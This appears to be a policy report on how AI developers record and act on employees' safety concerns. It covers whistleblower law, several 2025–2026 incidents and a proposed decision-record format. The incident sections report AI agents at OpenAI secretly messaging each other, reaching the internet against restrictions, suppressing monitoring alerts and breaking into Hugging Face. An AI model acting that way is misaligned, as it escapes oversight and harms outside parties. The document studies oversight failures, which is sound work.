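An employee might fail to show that the EU Whistleblower Directive covers her report, because a company can comply with the AI Act and still build something dangerous. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy reduces this problem by protecting good-faith reports even where it is uncertain how the law applies. It also names Compliance as the impartial function that follows up reports, and lets employees ask for a meeting. It does not mention the three-month limit for feedback or the right to hear the grounds for the company's response. Both apply under national law anyway, but an employee who read only the policy would not learn of them.

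The appendix explains when an employee may go public, such as when the company or an authority has taken no appropriate action within the time the law allows. Because a missed deadline can lead to public disclosure, OpenAI has a reason to answer these employees that it does not have for its American staff. Elsewhere, confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure (OpenAI, 2026).

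The EU directive requires employers to restrict who can see a reporter's identity and to keep reports only for as long as is necessary and proportionate. These rules are reasonable protections for the employee, but they also make it harder to notice, two years later, that three people in different teams had doubted the same test. A company could keep the technical details for longer under the name of the test, without identifying who raised the concern, but the directive does not require this.

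### Elsewhere in the United States

American whistleblowing laws mostly forbid retaliation, and some do not protect people who speak only to their employer. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who follows company advice and raises a concern internally first may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

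Campaigners often warn that reporting internally is risky. AIWI cites figures from the commission suggesting that 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involve people who first reported inside their company. That figure overstates the danger, because most people report internally first and so would account for most retaliation even if the route made no difference. The same article puts the share of successful whistleblowers who reported internally first at 75 per cent. The gap between the two figures hints that internal reporting is riskier, but they describe different groups of people. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious does not depend on these figures, since a company's own lawyers have to act in the company's interest.

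A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with some support from both parties, and it had not become law when AIWI wrote about it in January 2026. It would forbid retaliation against people who report certain AI dangers and violations, including to their own employer. As introduced, it would not require a developer to run a reporting channel or to record that a report arrived, what was decided or why, so it would do little for Ines if her company thanked her and then did nothing.

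Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that laws built around violations of existing rules might not protect people who warn of more exotic risks, such as unusually persuasive AI systems. He thought public health laws might cover some catastrophes, but was less sure they would cover these risks.

New York's RAISE Act mainly covers what frontier AI developers must publish and report to the state, and Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. California requires developers to give employees monthly updates and send their concerns to the directors each quarter, but the New York and Illinois measures do not necessarily do so.

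### Before a concern becomes a report

These deadlines and records depend on somebody reporting a concern through a recognised channel. The nuclear industry's Part 21 has the same limit. The limit may matter more in AI development, because OpenAI steers safety concerns towards ordinary meetings, where people are most likely to understand them.

Suppose Ines raises her doubts at the launch meeting on Wednesday. The head of the product team agrees that they are interesting and promises to look into them after the release. Neither OpenAI's policy nor SB 53 would require anyone to record this deferral. At Anthropic, the duty to document would apply only if she reported a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the European directive, the need for a record would depend on whether speaking up at such a meeting counted as a report, which depends on national law and on whom her employer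 has chosen to receive reports.

Ines could ensure there is a record by sending the same concern to Compliance or the anonymous line on Wednesday evening. OpenAI allows this at any time. But the head of the product team has just been friendly and has not refused her anything, so she may feel that a formal report would accuse him of something. Bert Dunn also did not use the formal channel while his informal one seemed to be working.

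## What happened to concerns raised inside AI developers in 2025 and 2026?

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw one of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) using an unauthorised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

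OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises it, and a 37-page technical report adds a detailed chronology. Both describe warning signs that staff noticed before the break-in but did not pass on to the people who needed them.

### Who knew about the message board

In May, while still in training, the agents left notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. By late June, agents taking a test of hacking ability were using it too. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test to find out what the models could do.

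| Date in 2026 | Who was involved | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | On-call responders | A security alert led them to agents in the hacking test, which were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
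| 5–7 July | Incident responders and their leaders | The store had crashed, and someone had gained administrator-level control of it. The leaders did not know about the message board | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the store. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | A new alert led them to the agents, and then to the break-in at Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

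The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

It is unclear whether anyone raised a concern in May. OpenAI says that the team "observed" the agents' behaviour, but not whether the team reported it or to whom. The team may have told nobody, in which case no reviewer had a concern to filter, or it may have told someone who appears not to have responded.

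The decision on 27 June is easier to classify. The responders confirmed that the alert was real and traced it to the agents, but advised that the test could carry on. OpenAI has not published their reasons. The responders may have been reassured that the activity came from the company's own hacking test, where some strange behaviour on the network was to be expected. In that case, they reclassified a warning about what the agents were doing as a security alert with a known cause. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident, which gives some support to this reading.

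The responders acted quickly on 5 July but repaired only the damage they could see, and the tests started again two days later. The leaders in charge did not know that the agents could communicate, so they had no reason to ask what the agents had been telling one another. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, confirmed this in a post that WIRED quoted, and added that the "investigative thesis of that day" had been very different from what the company now knew. When WIRED asked why the staff who had seen the message board apparently did not tell Stuckey and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

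Nobody at OpenAI is known to have written anything in May or June like the memo Bert Dunn wrote at Babcock and Wilcox, which set out how bad the next accident could be. The responders on 27 June knew a fact that the leaders needed eight days later, but neither group seems to have realised this.

### Would an earlier stop have helped?

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. The agents lost their first message board when OpenAI rebuilt the store, and by 8 July they had made another. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks when the first board was open. It later found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Acting on the May observation might have changed what the model learned, and so could have done more good than stopping one test in June. OpenAI has not published an estimate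 of either effect.

The restart on 7 July was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. If the leaders had known about the message board, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests off until they understood it.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts from the monitors that read its models' written reasoning, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, the responders apparently asked whether they had to stop the test and decided that they did not. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because they had just confirmed the alert. But that alert came from a different kind of monitoring tool, so the rule might not have applied.

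The company is also writing a protocol for signs that a model is acting against its developers' intentions. The route for escalating such signs is currently undefined. The protocol will cover behaviour that employees notice as well as automated alerts, and will name the teams that must respond and the people who can stop a run or approve a restart. The published outline does not mention recording why someone allowed a run to continue.

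### How far to trust OpenAI's account

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how they look. Its admissions are more credible because they go against that interest. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. The summary published the same day says that they "should" have, which admits a failure that the report does not. The summary also lists weak escalation as one of the causes of the incident.

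The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate the main findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved. None of them had to judge how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings.

The technical report ends with a table of key events, many of them timed to the minute. It lists agents first using the store to reach outside addresses at 18:24 on 26 May. The table covers technical events, so it leaves out the team that noticed the agents in May and the decision of 27 June, which each get a sentence or two elsewhere in the report. The report does not identify who let the test continue or explain why.

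Legal demands may uncover more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena. It also points out a gap in European law, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. The public learned of the June decision because Hugging Face had announced a breach and OpenAI then chose to explain it.

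### Emails about monitoring

A month later, on 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the break-in with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said that no extra security measures followed.

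Despite the headline, the executives did answer the employees, but their answer was about the release schedule. As reported, they did not claim that the monitoring was good enough. They treated a question about danger as a question about timing, which is another reclassification. Their answer is also hard to dispute, because everyone already knew that the release had a date, whereas an engineer could have tested a claim that the monitoring worked.

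New York Times reporters saw the messages in which the employees set out their worries, so there is little doubt that someone raised the concern in writing. The article does not make clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees alone. The article does not date the emails or name the executives who answered them. It discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

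Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took all reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He accepted "a need to move faster" on security and said that OpenAI had slowed some of its development. The article does not quote him confirming or denying the exchange with the executives.

OpenAI's account of the break-in suggests that the employees' concern was well founded. Before July, the company used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The emails may have been about a different kind of monitoring or different tests, so this does not prove that the two employees predicted the incident. But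 they correctly identified monitoring as an area of weakness, early enough for somebody to look into it.

The executives had reason to consider the computing power and staff time that monitoring takes. OpenAI says it now uses significantly more computing power for monitoring. By late August, the break-in had also led OpenAI to pause some training of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold.

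Two employees, possibly the same two, said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly. The article does not give the number of concerns in each category.

The article also describes how Patrick Wardle, of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw through OpenAI's official bug bounty scheme. His report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded quickly, and OpenAI then fixed the flaw. A researcher without friends there might have waited longer.

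### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees looked at the messages, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Some thought the user might be a real danger and the Canadian authorities should be told. Others doubted the case met the standard for involving the police. The company's leaders decided not to contact the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

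According to police, on 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died, as did Van Rootselaar.

The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* carried OpenAI's statement confirming that it had identified the account, considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and decided against one. In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI added that human reviewers had examined the account partly to decide whether it warranted a referral. The number of employees involved and their disagreement come from the press report.

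The company's threshold for telling the police was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company wrote in its letter that reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met this threshold. Someone can be dangerous without leaving evidence of a plan, so the decision may have depended on how strictly reviewers read the rule.

This was closer to a dismissal than anything that happened before the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI compared the case with a stated threshold, found that it fell short and closed it. The ban also narrowed the concern somewhat, since it dealt with the misuse of ChatGPT and left open whether the user might hurt someone. It may not have kept her off ChatGPT either. Global News reported that OpenAI later found a second account linked to her.

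Because OpenAI had applied a stated threshold, it could later apply a different one to the same case. By the time of the letter in late February, it had made the threshold "more flexible", and it dated the change to "several months ago", according to Global News. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI would refer the same messages to the police under the new criteria.

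Those dates suggest another missed opportunity. If OpenAI loosened its threshold several months before late February, it probably did so before the shooting. An old case in its files would then have met the new threshold, but nobody seems to have noticed until after the shooting, which left eight people dead. Solomon later asked the company to re-examine messages it had flagged over the previous year, and said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him such reassessments were already under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

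A referral might not have stopped the attack. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI argues that contacting the police without strong evidence can violate people's privacy and distress them. Many people write about violence without intending any, and in its statements on this case OpenAI does not say how many other users it flagged and chose not to report. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether reviewers missed an obvious danger or one of many similar cases.

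Lawsuits now dispute who made the decision and why. In some, plaintiffs allege that employees recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported on 22 September that British Columbia has also sued the company in California over its failure to warn the police.

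No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the threshold was not the real reason for the decision, and the case would look much less like an honest dismissal. Notes written in June 2025 would be the best evidence for either side, as in the dispute over the NRC's motives at Davis-Besse.

### Cases at other developers

The New York Times reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed incidents in which their models got out of a test, but it does not report whether anyone at those three companies had warned of them. OpenAI's failures may be better documented partly because it published more about them.

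The broadest collection of cases is AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up*, which covers six named people and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists. AIWI chose these 22 from more than 70 cases it reviewed. Some of the named people worked outside the main AI developers, at companies including Facebook and Tesla. The anonymous disclosures it describes date from March 2025 to February 2026.

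According to AIWI, xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them. The company appears not to have responded, although AIWI does not name the person who received the concerns. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it.

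Meta's case was different because managers had put their decision in writing. A 200-page internal document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and the legal team, the engineers and the chief ethicist had all approved it. Someone disclosed the document, and in August 2025 the public could see what Meta had permitted and who had agreed to it. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies. Companies that expect such a reaction may be less willing to record their decisions.

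Engineers at Anthropic voiced concern internally in early 2026 after the Pentagon asked the company to drop restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. AIWI does not report what managers told them. The engineers' concern was about a customer's demand, so it is a poor test of how Anthropic handles warnings about its own conduct.

All six named people tried internal channels first, and in every case the company eventually changed something. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for an explanation of Google's plan for a censored search engine in China before he resigned, and Google later ended the project. These cases are weak evidence that raising concerns internally works, because AIWI could include only people whose cases had become public. It would have missed anyone whose manager fixed the problem quickly, as well as anyone who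 gave up. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their accounts.

Six of the 16 anonymous cases come from OpenAI and five from xAI. Those companies may treat concerns worse than their rivals do, or their staff may talk to reporters more often.

### Concerns that changed a decision

Some warnings did work. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised, according to The New York Times. The announcement came two months after the break-in and a few days after OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI was receptive to its researchers' concerns, as Babcock and Wilcox was to Don Hallman's question after Three Mile Island.

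An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that the company had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time for more security work. It is unclear from the statement whether an employee's concern prompted the delay or managers had planned it.

Outsiders know even less about these decisions than about the failures. OpenAI has not published who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, which channel they used or how long they waited for an answer. The researchers may have told their managers in a meeting, in which case informal discussion worked as OpenAI's policy intends. But if they had to go over their managers' heads, other employees would benefit from knowing that.

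### Telling the press

By the autumn of 2026 many employees were taking their worries to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

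Two dozen sources are better evidence of widespread worry than two, but all of them were unnamed, some worked outside the companies, and they may have been repeating one another. Mills describes a debate and does not trace any one concern from the person who raised it to the person who decided on it, so readers cannot tell whether managers filtered these concerns, rejected them with reasons or were still considering them.

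Some of the dissent was public and came from senior staff. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. He was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he ran little risk of offending Amodei. A junior employee who wanted to call a particular model unsafe would be in a much weaker position.

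Earlier dissenters had used open letters and resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking about $2 million of his shares. He then joined other current and former AI employees in a public appeal called Right to Warn. When Google pushed out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after blocking the publication of her research, 7,000 people signed a letter of protest. Both cases drew legislators' attention. But people who resign lose the access that let them see the problem, and a letter that hundreds or thousands of people can sign is unlikely to describe a specific fault in a test.

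Talking to a reporter anonymously has fewer immediate consequences, but it is also risky. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and leaks can do harm, but an employee who knows about such a tool may stop writing concerns down in case a later leak makes their messages look suspicious. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives could show reporters their warnings only because they had put them in writing.

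The people who spoke to Axios were also debating whether the companies should keep their strongest models for internal use. Doing so would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios something similar: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A channel for raising concerns that becomes active only when a launch is approaching would not have prompted anyone to ask about the message board in May.

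## How could an AI developer record filtering decisions, and what stands in the way?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold, requires its staff to keep a file on every significant decision, whether someone raised the matter in a formal petition or only in a letter. Under the rule, 21 CFR 10.70, the file must contain individual employees' recommendations and reveal "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution", according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

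Employees who work or have worked on the matter may add a signed and dated memo of their own views. Nobody may alter or remove a finished memo, and later changes must go in a new document. An author who describes a colleague's views must give that colleague a copy. An AI developer could adopt most of these rules. If a manager wrote "Ines is satisfied with the cyberattack test", Ines would get a copy and could correct it.

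The FDA rule is less useful against filtering. It covers significant decisions, so a reviewer who does not act on a concern may have nothing to document. It sets no deadline, and it does not require a reply to the author of a memo or a condition for reopening the matter. Only people who have worked on a matter have the right to add a memo, and the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 may have had no part in the hacking tests that the board later affected.

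### Nine fields

A decision record for an AI developer could have nine fields.

| Field | Purpose | Filter it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The concern, in the words of the person who raised it | Lets readers check that the answer fits the concern | Narrowing |
| Dates of arrival and decision | Show how long the concern waited | Silence |
| Reviewer | Makes one named person responsible until somebody else accepts the concern | Referral |
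| Outcome, from a fixed list | Makes the reviewer state what he did and whether the work continues | Return |
| Reasons | Give others a claim they can test | Reclassification |
| Evidence the reviewer saw | Shows what he had not seen, and whether two concerns rest on the same evidence | Narrowing |
| What would reopen the matter | Tells other staff which new facts to report | Deferral |
| Next review date | Ends the wait even if no new facts appear | Deferral |
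| Reply from the person who raised it | Catches an answer to the wrong question | Narrowing and reclassification |

A referral should take effect only when the new reviewer accepts it. Under that rule, Jim Taylor at Babcock and Wilcox would have stayed responsible for Bert Dunn's memo until someone in Nuclear Service had signed for it.

The list of outcomes should include awkward ones such as "returned" and "deferred". A manager who tells Ines to raise her doubts elsewhere may think he has helped her, but choosing "returned" would remind him that nobody has yet looked at the test.

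The manager's written reasons have to address the danger. "The release is on Friday", for example, has no bearing on whether the model recognises the test. He could still go ahead because of the schedule, but he would have to write that he had not found out whether Ines was right.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-010* explains that the employee fills in one section of the non-concurrence form, the immediate supervisor fills in another, and the agency gives its evaluation and final position in a third. Only the agency's section is official. If an AI developer copied this layout, it would be harder for a reviewer to rewrite a concern into something easier to answer, and the company would not appear to endorse every claim its employees made.

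The reply gives the employee no veto. If Ines wrote "I still disagree", or "you have answered a question about customers, and I asked about attackers", the manager's decision would stand, but the next reader would know that the two of them had not settled the matter.

### A hypothetical record for May 2026

The hypothetical entry below assumes that a member of the team that saw the message board told a manager. Everything in it except the observation that OpenAI reported is invented.

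| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | "An agent in training is using our package store to exchange notes with other agents. Agents have also reached the internet when they should have been offline. If agents in the hacking tests learn to do this, they could help one another get out." |
| Dates | Arrived 27 May 2026, decided 28 May |
| Reviewer | The manager of the training run, by name |
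| Outcome | Deferred; training continues |
| Reasons | "The notes I have seen only ask for missing files. Closing the store would stop most of our runs for several days." |
| Evidence seen | Two notes and one network log, but not the store's full history or any other run |
| Reopens if | Anyone finds such notes in another run, or a security alert involves the store |
| Next review | 10 June 2026 |
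| Reply | "I can accept this for training. I don't think the hacking tests should share the store." |

The manager would have had to look at the matter again on 10 June, sixteen days before agents gained administrator-level control of the store. The security alert of 27 June would have met the condition for reopening it. On 5 July, the leaders dealing with the crashed store could have found the entry by searching for the store's name. They would then have known about the message board before the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

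But the responders on 27 June already knew about the message board and let the test continue. The May entry would have added that the behaviour was a month old and had begun outside the hacking tests, which might or might not have changed their advice. A record would not have repaired the store either, and the agents got out in July through a separate weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The entry could have helped only if it had led someone to keep the tests off or cut the agents' access to the store.

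The entry was also written with hindsight. In May, an engineer might have written only "agents are leaving odd files in the package store", and the manager might have seen no reason to mention security alerts.

### When to start a record

Most safety concerns at an AI developer begin in a chat message or a meeting, and recording them all would be impractical. If a company's 3,000 technical staff each voiced five concerns a week for 48 weeks of the year, there would be 720,000 to record. At five minutes each, writing the notes would take 60,000 hours, a year's work for more than 30 people, and nobody could read them all.

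A better point to start recording is when an employee has told someone who can act or escalate that something may cause serious harm, and work will continue before the concern is resolved. If the team fixes the problem or an explanation satisfies the employee, nobody has to write anything. If each of the 3,000 staff raised two such unresolved concerns a year, the company would have 6,000 records a year, which would take 500 hours at five minutes each.

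The rule should apply even when no one openly disagrees. If managers had to write a note only when an employee objected, they would not have had to write one about Ines's friendly launch meeting or Dunn's agreement with Nuclear Service.

Either Ines or the manager should be able to start the record, so that she does not depend on him recognising her message as a safety concern. She could mark the message in the chat program, and software could copy her words, the date and the names into the record. The manager would add the outcome, a condition for reopening and a review date. He would complete the other fields only if Ines objected, if the concern reached Compliance or if the possible harm was very severe. If he added nothing within five working days, the software would send the open entry to his own manager.

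Incidents need a similar rule. OpenAI's planned incident protocol could require whoever approves a restart to complete a record first. On 7 July 2026, that requirement would have made someone write down what they knew about the crashed store and what they had not yet checked.

### Lawsuits and legal privilege

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A signed note from May showing that a manager had read a warning and let the work continue would be useful evidence for the state.

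California has already used a disclosure by OpenAI against the company. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's statement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

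Keeping fewer records would not necessarily protect a company. Bonta also complained that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" hides how far it has broken the law. A company that doesn't record its decisions still has emails, chat messages and former employees, and these are more likely to preserve the warning than the reasons for setting it aside. If the manager in May had ordered a check and set a date to look again, his note would be among the company's best evidence that it had acted responsibly.

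However, a record of a careless decision would hurt the company, whatever fields the record contained. A developer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that full records would cost the company more in court than they saved. The public would still benefit from the records, which is an argument for requiring them by law instead of leaving the choice to each company.

Some lawyers would prefer to run the reviews themselves so that legal privilege would cover the discussions. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If agents had reached the internet, OpenAI could not hide that fact by reporting it to a lawyer. But it might be able to withhold a reviewer's reasons if the reviewer gave them to get legal advice. Sharing a privileged document with outsiders can end the protection,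 so the lawyers would have a reason to keep such documents from an independent auditor.

The company could keep the record of a decision separate from any request for legal advice about it. The manager who made the decision would write the record as part of their ordinary work, without a lawyer. If they also wanted legal advice, they would ask for it in another document and note in the record only that they had asked. The company would have to accept that a court could probably see the record.

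### Fear and anonymity

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed the two men's account.

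Balesni's post is weak evidence about how staff would react to a decision record, because he was describing a fear of being caught talking to outsiders and had just lost his job. Still, people who worry about searches are unlikely to welcome a database of each person's concerns. Some hospital staff in the earlier studies also spoke up only when nobody took notes.

The company could reduce this fear by recording only what the reviewer decided, not the rest of the conversation. It could also bar managers from using the records in appraisals or leak investigations, and let an outside auditor see who had opened each file. Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer concerns staff raise when a company records them. A developer could find out by introducing the record in half of its teams, then comparing the two halves on the number of concerns raised and the answers to an anonymous survey. If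 staff in the teams with the record raised far fewer concerns, the developer would need to change it.

Anonymous staff can already exchange messages with a reviewer, and OpenAI states that its Integrity Line gives Compliance no access to data that would identify them. An anonymous employee could therefore read the decision and reply to it.

An employee's own words are harder to disguise. If only four people could have seen the notes in the package store, removing the employee's name from the record would not protect that employee. The employee should be able to approve a paraphrase for other staff to read, while the original stays in a restricted file. A paraphrase makes it easier to narrow the concern, but the employee would have checked it first. In a team of four, even a good paraphrase may reveal who raised the concern, and the employee should be told this before choosing who can read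 it.

### Delay, trade secrets and self-protection

Writing a few lines takes minutes, but that delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so responders should stop the work first and write afterwards. A pause under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule should never depend on a written record.

Launches are harder to handle. If an unfinished record blocked a release, any employee could hold up any product by raising a concern at the last minute. If it had no effect, managers would leave the paperwork until after the launch. One compromise would let the release go ahead once a named executive had read the open concerns and signed to confirm it. This would take some of the executive's time, but it would have kept Ines's doubts from being reduced to a one-line summary.

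Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict access to the records than to not keep them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A record of how agents got out of a test could be both useful to malicious actors and commercially sensitive. Staff could read it while the company published only separate counts of the concerns it had deferred, those overdue for review and those it had reopened.

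Companies and outside researchers have begun to agree on how to handle confidential information. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research group, sets out the terms on which it will study how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be redacted from the published report, but its board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full version. Transluce can also tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

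A reviewer who expects others to read his reasons may write them to protect himself. He could write "discussed with the appropriate stakeholders" about almost any concern, and the phrase closely resembles one of the outcomes in OpenAI's policy. A ban on later changes, like the FDA's, would stop him from rewriting the note after an accident, but he could still write an evasive note to begin with.

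He would find it harder to be evasive about which evidence he had seen or what would change his mind, especially if Ines could reply. An auditor could also compare a sample of records with the original messages and look for reviewers who always gave the same reason. A clever reviewer could still write a plausible record of a bad decision, but he would have to commit to something that a later test might contradict.

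### Who should check the records

The obvious candidates are a committee of the company's board, an outside auditor and a regulator.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Can see everything and demand changes from executives | Often relies on managers to tell it what matters |
| Outside auditor | Has less reason to protect the company, and may publish | Sees only what the company agrees to show |
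| Regulator | Can have a legal right to inspect and to impose penalties | May make reviewers more defensive, and may lack expertise |

Outside auditors have attracted most of the attention in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model would not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures around a model, including how it responds to worrying behaviour.

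In October Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR will publish its results. Such a team could in principle follow a concern from the first chat message to the final decision. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people could not audit a leading AI developer, because employee-level access would give them too much material to review.

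Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor who finds that managers failed to pass on a warning should not have to worry about losing a larger contract.

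OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announces agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The announced tasks concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors detect that behaviour. None of the tasks involves checking what managers did with employees' warnings.

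The terms would also make that hard to check. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the employees' chat system. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee whose concern had stalled therefore could not confidentially use Apollo to get around a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

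*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had put off a concern in May, a signed note recording that decision in May might serve as independent proof, although OpenAI could still ask for redactions.

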